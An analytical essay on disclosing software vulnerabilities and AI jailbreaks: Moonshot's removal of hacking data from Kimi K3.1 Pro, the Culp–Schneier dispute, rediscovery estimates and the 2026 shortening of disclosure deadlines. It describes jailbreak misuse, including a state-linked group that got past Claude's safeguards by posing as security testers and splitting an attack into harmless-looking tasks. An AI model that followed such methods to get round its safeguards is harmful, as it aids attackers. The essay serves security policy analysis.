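Attackers still face some obstacles, because the largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Many users will therefore rent machines or use the model through a hosting company, which could watch for abuse and close accounts. A well-funded group that runs the model on its own servers would avoid this monitoring.

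### Taking out the knowledge before release

Since the developer can't repair downloaded copies, it has to protect against misuse before the first download. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. A jailbreak works by getting past a model's refusal to share what it knows, so it can't extract knowledge the model never learned. AISI sees early evidence that this approach can prevent a model from learning harmful skills while preserving harmless ones, but considers it unclear how precise and effective it is in practice.

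In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to reduce the hacking skill itself in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits in joint British and American tests published by the US standards agency NIST.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its later training grew. The company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the model's trial-and-error training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

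Moonshot then ran the model on an internal test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each vulnerability, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would run code of its choosing. Moonshot also tested a version trained with the removed data left in, which shows the effect of removing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test.

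| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and a model that solves four out of five such tasks is still very useful to an attacker. The effect was probably limited because writing an exploit draws on the same skills as finding and fixing bugs, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The method may work better in biology, because a model can be a good programmer without knowing how to grow a virus.

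According to Constantin, Moonshot wanted to avoid extending what freely available models can do. It did not aim for a harmless model. It met its goal on its own test, where the released version scored below DeepSeek's model and the uncut version would have scored above it. Maier points out that outsiders can't check the company's comparison with closed models because the test was internal.

The weights went online on 4 November, and AISI has since tested the model on attacks against three simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a June 2026 model to which Anthropic restricts access, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. So on these tasks, which involve breaking into whole networks, Moonshot did advance what freely available models can do. AISI had no version trained with the missing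 data for comparison, so it can't tell how much stronger that data would have made Kimi.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) quotes AISI's statement that the model refused none of its cyber tasks and needed no jailbreak or modification. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Someone who wants a more skilled model can try to train the removed material back into a downloaded copy, and Moonshot cannot prevent it.

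## Does publishing an exploit help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing an exploit may get a flaw fixed sooner, but it also tells more attackers about the flaw before it is fixed. Security researchers' best-known dispute over this was in autumn 2001, after a year of damaging computer worms, and people still use the same arguments about jailbreaks.

### The quarrel of 2001

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed his own profession for helping the people who wrote five worms, including Code Red and Nimda. He pointed out that researchers had already published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw the worms used. Some of the worms contained the published code, with the same file names. This is unusually direct evidence that publication helped attackers, since someone who had worked out the attack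 alone would be unlikely to have chosen the same names.

Culp also denied that publication helps users much. An administrator has to install the patch and can do so without knowing how the attack works, just as people take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publication also did not frighten users into patching. Vendors had released the patches up to a year before the worms struck, and few people had installed them.

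Bruce Schneier, who ran a security company, replied within weeks in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). He wrote that when finders reported flaws privately, CERT/CC waited for a patch before publishing and vendors had no reason to hurry, so many flaws stayed open for years. If a finder announced a flaw without giving details, the vendor could call it "theoretical". In Schneier's account, vendors began to fix flaws quickly only after researchers published full details, including code.

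*Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (Schneier, 2007) explains in economic terms why publication gets vulnerabilities fixed. A vulnerability mostly harms the vendor's customers, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem. Publication makes that problem bad enough to be worth fixing. By 2007, researchers usually gave vendors a head start before publishing. Schneier approved, but thought vendors used the head start only because the finder could still threaten to publish everything.

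He also claimed that users who know about a flaw can judge their own risk, and that other researchers can learn from the mistake and use the demonstration code to test the patch.

The two men disagreed less than their language suggests. Culp wanted finders to tell the public which products were affected, how bad the damage could be and how to prevent it. Schneier agreed that handing out easy-to-use attack tools is irresponsible, and he opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. They disagreed about the levels of detail in between, where a finder explains the flaw or releases a proof of concept. Both also had a stake in the answer, since Microsoft's products were among the worms' targets and Schneier's company sold protection against attacks.

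### A simple model of harm

Schneier pictured the danger from a vulnerability as a curve that rises and falls over time, and called the area under it the "window of exposure". The simplest version is a rectangle:

harm = attacks per day × days exposed

Suppose Larkspur's vendor would take 90 days to fix a secret flaw but only 20 days to fix a published one. Publication then reduces harm only if it multiplies daily attacks by less than 90/20 = 4.5. If a few attackers already know the flaw and carry out 10 attacks a day, secrecy leads to 900 attacks before the fix. Publication leads to 800 if it raises the rate to 40 a day, and to 1,200 if it raises the rate to 60.

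This calculation treats every hotel as safe once the patch is out, though some will install it late. If half the remaining hotels install the patch every 30 days, the patch gap adds as many attacks as about 43 more days of full exposure (30/ln 2). But attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. If they then attack at the public rate of 40 a day whether or not the finder published early, the patch gap adds about 1,730 attacks in both cases, and the break-even point stays at 4.5.

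If a flaw will never be fixed, publishing an exploit can't shorten the time users are exposed, and any increase in attacks leaves them worse off. The exception is a flaw that users can avoid another way, such as by giving up the product.

The model counts all attacks as equal, but the few people who know a secret flaw tend to choose valuable targets, while the many who learn of it after publication may attack anyone. It also covers only one flaw, whereas Schneier's main claim is about the flaws that come after it. A vendor that expects publication may patch faster or write better software in the first place, and the Larkspur calculation omits that benefit.

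### When nobody else knows

The model also applies only if at least one attacker already knows the flaw. If none does, secrecy leads to no attacks, and publication can only add some. The risk of secrecy is then that an attacker finds the flaw later.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper, turned this into a formula. He imagined a finder who can either tell the vendor, who then announces the flaw and the patch together, or tell nobody. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow the announcement, and C_priv the cost of attacks by a small group that knows the flaw before the public does. Let p be the probability that someone else finds the flaw. Rescorla assumed that this person is always an attacker, which favours disclosure. Telling the vendor costs C_pub for certain, and silence costs p × (C_priv + C_pub) on average, so disclosure pays only if

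p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if private attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, disclosure is worthwhile only if someone else is more than 80% likely to find the flaw.

This argument goes further than Culp's. It counts against even a quiet report to the vendor, because the announcement starts the attacks and many users install patches late.

To estimate p, Rescorla used a US government database of vulnerabilities found between 1997 and 2002. If finders were using up the supply of flaws in a program, they should have found fewer as the program aged. He looked at four operating systems and saw no clear decline, which suggests a supply so large that two people will rarely find the same flaw. When he pooled 1,391 vulnerabilities and ignored biases that favoured disclosure, he still got a half-life of about two and a half years. He concluded that the evidence did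 not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort, but did not prove the opposite either.

His result depends on leaving out the pressure on vendors, which is the core of Schneier's case. He left it out because he knew of no good evidence for it. His estimate of p was indirect, and it predates AI systems that can search the same code for anyone who runs them. He also made an exception for flaws that attackers are already using, because disclosure then has an immediate benefit.

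### Do vendors patch faster after publication?

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested whether disclosure pushes vendors to patch faster. Using cases from the early 2000s, they compared patch times for public vulnerabilities with patch times for those only the vendor knew about. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If that ratio holds throughout the wait for a patch, an average wait of 90 days falls to about 36. In the harm model, publication would then have to multiply attacks by less than 2.5 to reduce harm, which is a stricter limit than the made-up figure of 4.5.

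Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalysed their data, concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch in one model and 63% longer in another, after adjusting for severity and other factors. Before adjustment, the public flaws stayed unpatched longer. The blogger suggested that this was because finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors hurry to fix those.

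That conclusion looks shaky. Both models explain little of the variation in patching times, and the blogger seems to have misread the direction of the effect. In this kind of statistical model, a positive coefficient normally means the patch arrives sooner, and his coefficients for severity and, on average, for private reports are positive. On his reading, vendors would be slower to patch severe flaws, which contradicts his own explanation for the plot. The reanalysis is therefore poor support for Schneier, but it shows how much the answer depends on separating publicity from severity. Arora and colleagues' estimate is better evidence, though it describes vendors of more than twenty years ago.

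### How many more attacks does publication bring?

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks before and after software flaws became public. They worked at the security company Symantec and had records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. They checked whether files known to exploit particular vulnerabilities had appeared on these computers before the vulnerabilities were disclosed.

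A study reported by The Register (2012) identified 18 zero-day attacks between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously noticed. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months, according to eWeek. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

These results offer evidence for both sides of the 2001 quarrel. Schneier had said that attackers sometimes know a flaw for months or years before the vendor does, and here they did. But a 100,000-fold rise in attacks is far more than faster patching could offset, since even a thousandfold rise would produce more attacks in one day than the earlier rate did in 312 days.

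The 100,000-fold rise is a maximum, and it starts from a very low base because attackers who hold a zero-day often save it for a few chosen victims. Attackers had found all 18 vulnerabilities before they were made public, so the study doesn't measure how often attackers know about an ordinary flaw. Bilge and Dumitras also compared attacks before and after disclosure, not releases with and without exploit code, so the rise might have been almost as large after a cautious announcement with a patch.

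In a 2015 study closer to the choice a finder faces, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared attacks on vulnerabilities released through full disclosure with attacks on those released through limited disclosure. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, add that attacks also ended sooner. The total volume of attacks stayed about the same.

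If full disclosure mainly makes attacks happen earlier, the harm it does depends on who has patched by then. An early attack is more likely to hit an unpatched machine, so the same number of attempts can do more damage. The study was observational, and finders may choose full disclosure for flaws that differ in other ways, such as those that vendors have ignored.

Even when a patch exists, attackers often exploit a vulnerability before users install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an older analysis in which attackers exploited vulnerabilities faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months studied. The security company VulnCheck counted 159 vulnerabilities first reported as exploited in the first quarter of 2025, and attackers had used 28.3% of them within a day of publication.

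That last figure includes zero-days that attackers were already using, so publication didn't cause all of those attacks. It also leaves out the far larger number of published flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

If attackers don't yet know about a flaw, withholding the exploit after the patch is out protects users for less time than it used to when attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within half an hour, as Anand did with React. Releasing an exploit before the patch helps attackers much more, because they have no code changes to study. Faster exploit writing has therefore probably made it more important whether a finder publishes before or after the patch, and less important whether they include code afterwards.

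### Why AI research may differ from software

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics, borrowing from computer security, argued that malicious people would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed the model to prepare.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned that AI researchers who borrow arguments from computer security's disclosure debate should not also assume its conclusion that disclosure often helps defenders. Whether publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and resources to use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the finding but not to discover it themselves.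 Working exploit code widens this zone to include people with very little skill.

Publication helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the problem and can act on the information. Someone has to work on a solution, an effective one has to be possible, and it has to reach the people at risk at a reasonable cost.

Software vulnerabilities often do well on these tests. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have required someone to visit every building.

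Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. A detector could help, but it might have to monitor ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't weigh the other benefits of open science.

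They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, because if every researcher reasoned this way, everything would get published. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### A jailbreak for a hosted model, and one for an open-weight model

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research that helps people build AI tools. A jailbreak is a flaw in an existing system, which makes it more like a software vulnerability, at least when the developer still controls the system.

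| Factor | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find a way in anyway? | Cheaply on weakly defended models, at much greater cost on the best ones | Usually, since they can remove the refusals |
| Who can use the finding for defence? | The developer, and rivals with the same weakness | Developers of later models, and companies choosing a model |
| Is there a fix? | Often a partial one | Only for new versions |
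| Does the fix spread? | To every user at once | Not to copies that attackers keep |

On a weakly defended hosted model such as Grok 4.5, a published jailbreak saves an attacker little effort, because a random search easily finds one. FAR.AI's search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so publishing a jailbreak for either model could give people one they would never have found themselves. Pasting a prompt takes almost no skill, so there is a wide "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who can use a jailbreak but could not find it.

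The developer is the only defender who can change the model, and a private report gives it what it needs to do so. Suppose the developer would fix a privately reported jailbreak in three days and a published one in two. Publication then reduces harm only if it raises the daily number of attacks by less than half, which seems unlikely for a prompt that anyone can paste. The case for publishing before a fix is much stronger when the developer ignores the report, because publicity could then shorten a long delay.

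Rescorla noted that his calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it, but he suspected that attackers study patches to learn what changed. This is harder with a hosted model, because attackers get no copy of the new classifier to compare with the old one. They can still test which prompts have stopped working, but that tells them less than the code would.

Publishing an exploit for an open-weight model changes less for both attackers and defenders. According to the summary of Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, so attackers have other ways in. Under the harm model, any extra attack is a pure loss because no fix will reach the attackers' copies, but publication may add few attacks. The published exploit could still help a company decide whether to build a product on the model, or help the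 developer protect the next version.

Publishing a jailbreak tested only on an open-weight model can still endanger a hosted one, because the same jailbreak may work on both. If it does, the finder should report it to the hosted model's developer before publishing, as with any other jailbreak of that model.

### What is known about misuse of jailbreaks?

People have used jailbreaks to seek help with real attacks, but there is little evidence about where those jailbreaks came from. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members to jailbreak AI models so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. Both reports are second-hand, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say which jailbreaks the groups used or how much the answers helped.

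Developers can report misuse firsthand because they see what users type. In January 2025, Google's threat analysts described a handful of people who had pasted publicly available jailbreak prompts into its Gemini model, with small changes, to ask for things such as malware. Gemini refused. This is a rare case in which someone traced attempted misuse to published prompts, and it fits FAR.AI's expectation that developers block widely circulated wording.

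Anthropic reported a much more serious case in November 2025. A group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The group got past the safeguards by posing as legitimate security testers and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic did not attribute this approach to any published jailbreak, and a state-backed group could well have thought of it on its own.

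Developers are most likely to notice the prompts they already know, so these two cases are weak evidence that published jailbreaks fail and only homemade ones work. Someone who rewords a published jailbreak may escape detection, or may appear to have invented it independently. Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with its developer.

No one knows what share of successful misuse began with a published jailbreak, or how many of those attackers would have found another way. Developers of hosted models have the records to answer part of this. For jailbreaks with a known publication date, they could count how often people used each one before and after that date, as Bilge and Dumitras did with software exploits.

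## How does coordinated disclosure work, and why are its deadlines shrinking?

Most professionals who look for software flaws have settled on a compromise between Culp's position and Schneier's, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a vulnerability privately to the vendor and publishes it after the vendor has released a fix or a deadline has passed. Until then, the people who know about it agree to keep it secret, an arrangement called an embargo. For about a decade, the best-known deadline was 90 days. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced that they would cut theirs, in most cases to 30 days.

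### How the 90-day norm arose

CERT/CC opened in 1988, after a worm written by the student Robert Morris disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. It waited for a patch before publishing a flaw, and researchers who lost patience with this turned to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993, where anyone could post the full details. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed.

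Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used products, including other companies'. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, twice as long as CERT/CC, but enforced the limit much more strictly. In January 2015, it published an unfixed Windows flaw two days before the patch was due, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month, it added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors whose patch was almost ready. Under the "90 + 30" rule it followed from 2021, vendors had up to 90 days to fix a flaw, and users then had 30 days to install the patch before Project Zero published the details.

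### PHP, from private report to publication

In August 2026, the security firm Calif found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites by some estimates. Its researchers were using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol as part of *Patch the Planet*, the company's programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and a second one. Both flaws let an attacker remotely run code on a website's server.

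A coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the vendor, which for PHP is a small team that maintains the code. Someone then has to confirm the flaw, usually by reproducing it with the finder's proof of concept. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), OpenAI, Wiz and others did this for PHP. The maintainers led the work on a patch, and the embargo lasted about two months. During that time, companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, prepared protections that would work even on unpatched servers.

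The CVE Program, an international catalogue of vulnerabilities, gives each flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Participants can reserve the number during the embargo. When the patch is ready, the vendor releases it with an advisory, a notice of which versions are affected and what users should do. PHP's maintainers released their patches for CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 on 21 October. The finder normally publishes the technical details last.

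The PHP embargo broke down just before the release, when Chainguard, which sells ready-patched open-source software, shipped the fixes to its customers. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified this by citing reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the official patches.

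How we judge Chainguard depends on whether attackers already had an exploit. If they did, the company protected its customers and gave away little. If they did not, it gave anyone who compared the old and new versions a chance to find the flaws while most servers had no patch. Either way, the secrecy ended quickly. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that proofs of concept had appeared by the day of the release. Mass attacks began soon afterwards. Many site owners had already taken their websites offline as a precaution.

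### The deadline as a bargaining tool

PHP's maintainers wanted to fix the flaws, but a finder can't assume that every vendor will. Schneier thought vendors hurried only because finders could still publish. Finders make that threat specific by setting a deadline. The researcher who found the Larkspur flaw, for example, might tell the vendor that the details will go online on 1 June.

The vendor has to believe that the finder will publish at the deadline. If a finder grants every request for more time, vendors will always ask for it, and the deadline will no longer press them to finish a fix. For this reason, Project Zero gives every vendor the same number of days and records its exceptions publicly. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports five exceptions in 12 years.

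But if the researcher carries out the threat, the hotels suffer along with the vendor. The best deadline is therefore one that vendors almost always meet. By that standard, 90 days worked well, because Project Zero reported in early 2020 that vendors were fixing almost 98% of its findings in time. But most of those vendors were large companies with paid security staff. A volunteer who maintains a program at weekends gets the same 90 days and has no staff to help.

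### When many vendors share a flaw

The bargaining is harder when a flaw affects many vendors. PHP reaches users through makers of Linux systems, hosting companies and others, who may each have to adapt the patch to their own versions. The slowest vendor wants a long embargo, but any vendor that publishes early exposes everyone else's users.

Telling more organisations gives more users a patch on the first day, but it also makes a leak more likely. For illustration, if each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one of n leaks it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 organisations, 40% for 50 and 63% for 100.

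Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, were kept secret under one of the best-known long embargoes. Project Zero reported them to chip makers in June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. They published six days early because outsiders had begun to guess the secret from unusual changes made to Linux's public code in preparation for the disclosure.

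Some companies now share unpublished flaws through membership schemes. In June 2026, Chainguard launched one called Athena, with members including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorganChase. Members submit findings through an encrypted portal and choose who may see them and how long the embargo lasts. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology sector, objects that the security of free software will increasingly depend on subscriptions and memberships. Projects and users outside such a scheme may learn of a flaw later than its members do. Chainguard shipped the PHP fixes early four months after launching Athena.

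### Rediscovery

An embargo can also fail without a leak if someone else finds the same flaw. Three teams independently discovered Meltdown in 2017, although the design behind it was many years old. The p in Rescorla's formula is the probability of such rediscovery, and two studies from 2017 estimated it more directly than he could.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicates among more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered within a year.

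The two studies measured different things. The people who built RAND's collection wanted flaws that would stay secret, so they may have chosen ones that were hard to find. Herr and his co-authors studied popular products whose makers often pay for reports, which leads many people to search the same code. Both studies could miss an attacker who found a flaw and told nobody.

If the chance of rediscovery in one period is r, and each period is independent, the chance over t periods is

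1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 5.7% a year, the chance during a 90-day embargo (about a quarter of a year) is 1 − 0.943^0.25, or about 1.5%. The table compares this with the upper estimate of Herr and his co-authors and with a much higher rate, invented for illustration.

| Length of embargo | At 5.7% a year (RAND) | At 20% a year (Herr and others) | At 20% a month (hypothetical) |
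|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 2.8% | 28% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 3.7% | 36% |
| 90 days | 1.5% | 5.4% | 49% |

Cutting an embargo from 90 to 30 days prevents about one rediscovery per hundred embargoes at RAND's rate, and 29 at the hypothetical rate. The formula probably understates the risk early in an embargo, because people often examine the same code at the same time. In the Android sample, finders rediscovered 20% of the flaws within 90 days.

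AI has probably raised the rate of rediscovery, since many people can now run similar models on the same code. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no figure. In one case, Calif and Wiz both found one of the PHP flaws. In another, according to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the security firm AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. At a July 2026 CVE Program forum, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom described organisations that find a flaw themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later.

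Many of Anthropic's reports also turned out to duplicate its other findings, which is partly why its count of reported vulnerabilities fell between October and November 2026, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). These were not independent discoveries, but they suggest that an attacker with a similar model would find some of the same flaws.

These examples all come from people who reported what they found, and nobody has counted the flaws that were never rediscovered. The examples make a rediscovery rate well above RAND's plausible, but they aren't enough to determine whether it is 2% a month or 20%. The difference matters because the case for a 30-day deadline is weak at RAND's rate and much stronger at the hypothetical one.

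A vulnerability can also stay secret for a long time and then suddenly become public. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the PHP problem for two years before it became public. A flaw that nobody exploited in 2024 may be much easier to find with the tools of 2026.

### Patches turned into exploits

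The vendor itself ends much of the secrecy by releasing the patch. Even if the advisory is vague, attackers can work backwards from the changed code to the flaw, as Anand did with React.

Open-source projects have an additional problem because their developers often discuss and store a fix in public before they release it. Strangers probed Madhavapeddy's website within minutes of such a discussion, and he has since argued that AI agents make traditional embargoes less effective in open source. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), he wants projects to patch and release faster. A project could instead keep the fix private until the release, but then fewer people can check it for mistakes.

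*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), which sets out Project Zero's new rules, treats the time from patch to exploit as zero. Silvanovich calls this "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". It fits PHP, where nearly every attacker could find a target, but it is a worst case for most flaws, which nobody is known to exploit. Speakers at the CVE forum stressed that the number of published flaws is growing much faster than the number attackers use. But a vendor can't know in advance whether attackers will exploit a particular flaw, so it is reasonable to plan for the worst case.

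### The changes of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its "90 + 30" rule with a policy it calls "Full X". It will publish each vulnerability X days after reporting it, regardless of when or whether the vendor patches it. X is 90 for now and will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic also announced shorter deadlines for the flaws its Claude models find in other people's software.

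| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 for the rest (previously 90) |
| Full details if the patch comes early | On the deadline | Usually 30 days after the patch (previously 45) |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions only | Usually 14 days, if the maintainer asks and is making progress |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

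Both organisations give faster discovery by AI as a reason. Project Zero adds that it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. Under the old rule, its staff often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree whether a flaw counted as fixed. They will still track fixes, but a fix no longer changes the disclosure date, so software can handle the schedule. Project Zero has also dropped its grace period.

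The fixed date changes the vendor's incentives, because each day sooner that the vendor patches gives its users another day to install the patch before the details come out. Under the old rule, users got 30 days whether the vendor patched on day 20 or day 85. Under Full 90, Project Zero publishes on day 90, so patching on day 20 gives users 70 days and patching on day 85 gives them only 5. When the deadline falls to 30 days, though, even a vendor that patches on day 20 will leave its users only 10 days.

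#### Should severity count?

Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious flaws because they do more damage if an attacker finds them. Silvanovich argues that severity should not determine the deadline, because it affects how much a flaw can harm users but not how likely attackers are to find it.

Her premise seems roughly right, although attackers presumably search hardest for the flaws that are most useful to them. Her conclusion doesn't follow from it. The expected harm from a flaw is the chance that an attacker finds it multiplied by the damage it would do, and severity determines the damage. A maintainer who can fix only one of two flaws this month should fix the worse one. Project Zero's better argument is that it reports only flaws of substantial severity, so sorting them further would bring little benefit and require a lot of negotiation. Anthropic also reports minor flaws, so it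 has more reason to sort them by severity.

Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about how severe a flaw is. A maintainer could therefore gain 15 days by rating a serious flaw as moderate.

#### Should the finder wait after a patch?

Anthropic gives users time to install a patch before it publishes full technical details. Project Zero considers this delay pointless now that attackers can learn the same details from the patch, and believes the delay can give users a false sense of security.

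Waiting to publish details after a patch protects users less than it used to, but it may still help. An attacker who can direct an AI agent to study the patch loses perhaps an hour, while one who only runs finished code has to wait until somebody publishes some. In the PHP case, somebody did so almost at once, so Anthropic's 30-day wait would have made no difference. For an obscure program, it could be weeks before anyone else writes an exploit, and the finder's write-up might be the first usable guide. Details also help defenders recognise attacks and test their protections. The choice of when to publish probably matters most for small open-source projects, which make up much of Anthropic's work and less of Project Zero's.

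### Can maintainers keep up?

A shorter deadline makes users safer only if the vendor fixes the flaw sooner. Suppose Larkspur's vendor would take 90 days under a 90-day deadline. Under a 30-day deadline, it either finishes on day 30 or misses the deadline and still takes 90 days. For each case, we can count the days when an outsider knows about the flaw and no patch exists.

At the hypothetical rediscovery rate of 20% a month, a 90-day embargo leaves users exposed for about 24 days on average, counting days when someone else knows the flaw and no patch is available. A 30-day deadline cuts that to 3 days if the vendor meets it, but raises it to 63 if the vendor still takes 90 days, because the details are public for the last 60. The shorter deadline therefore reduces average exposure only if vendors meet it at least 65% of the time. At RAND's rediscovery rate, a 90-day embargo leaves users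 exposed for less than one day on average, so vendors would have to meet the 30-day deadline 99% of the time.

This calculation favours short deadlines in two ways. It assumes that whoever rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, and it counts a day when everyone knows about the flaw as no worse than a day when one person does. But it leaves out users who protect themselves once they hear of the flaw. It also covers only one flaw, while Project Zero hopes that deadline pressure will make vendors fix all flaws faster.

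The vendors Project Zero consulted had similar worries. They feared that shortening the deadline immediately would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that their staff would fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones that had no deadline, and that some vendors might give up on a deadline they could not meet. Project Zero responded by delaying the 30-day deadline until 2028.

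Anthropic has published figures on how maintainers are coping. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts what happened to the flaws its models found in open-source software up to 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
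| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The reports went to 680 projects, and Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the reports. Maintainers did not necessarily miss the deadline for the rest, since some reports were recent and a maintainer may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without the outside firms' check, so some of those may be mistaken. Still, maintainers have received many more reports than they have fixed, and from January they will have a third to half as much time for each new report.

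The dashboard also shows a delay before flaws are reported, which no deadline covers. The countdown starts when the maintainer receives the report, so cutting the deadline by 60 days doesn't shorten this delay, and an attacker could find the flaw in the meantime. Most of the 37,966 candidates still await review, and Anthropic says it hasn't yet reported many that reviewers have confirmed. It describes human review as the slowest part of the process.

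Anthropic has not always kept its own deadline either. A few weeks after the dashboard's launch, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, noticed that ten findings were more than 90 days old and still secret. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was holding overdue reports of serious flaws. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days and will start publishing the reports in January. The delay helped the maintainers, and perhaps their users, but it also taught the maintainers that Anthropic might not enforce its deadline.

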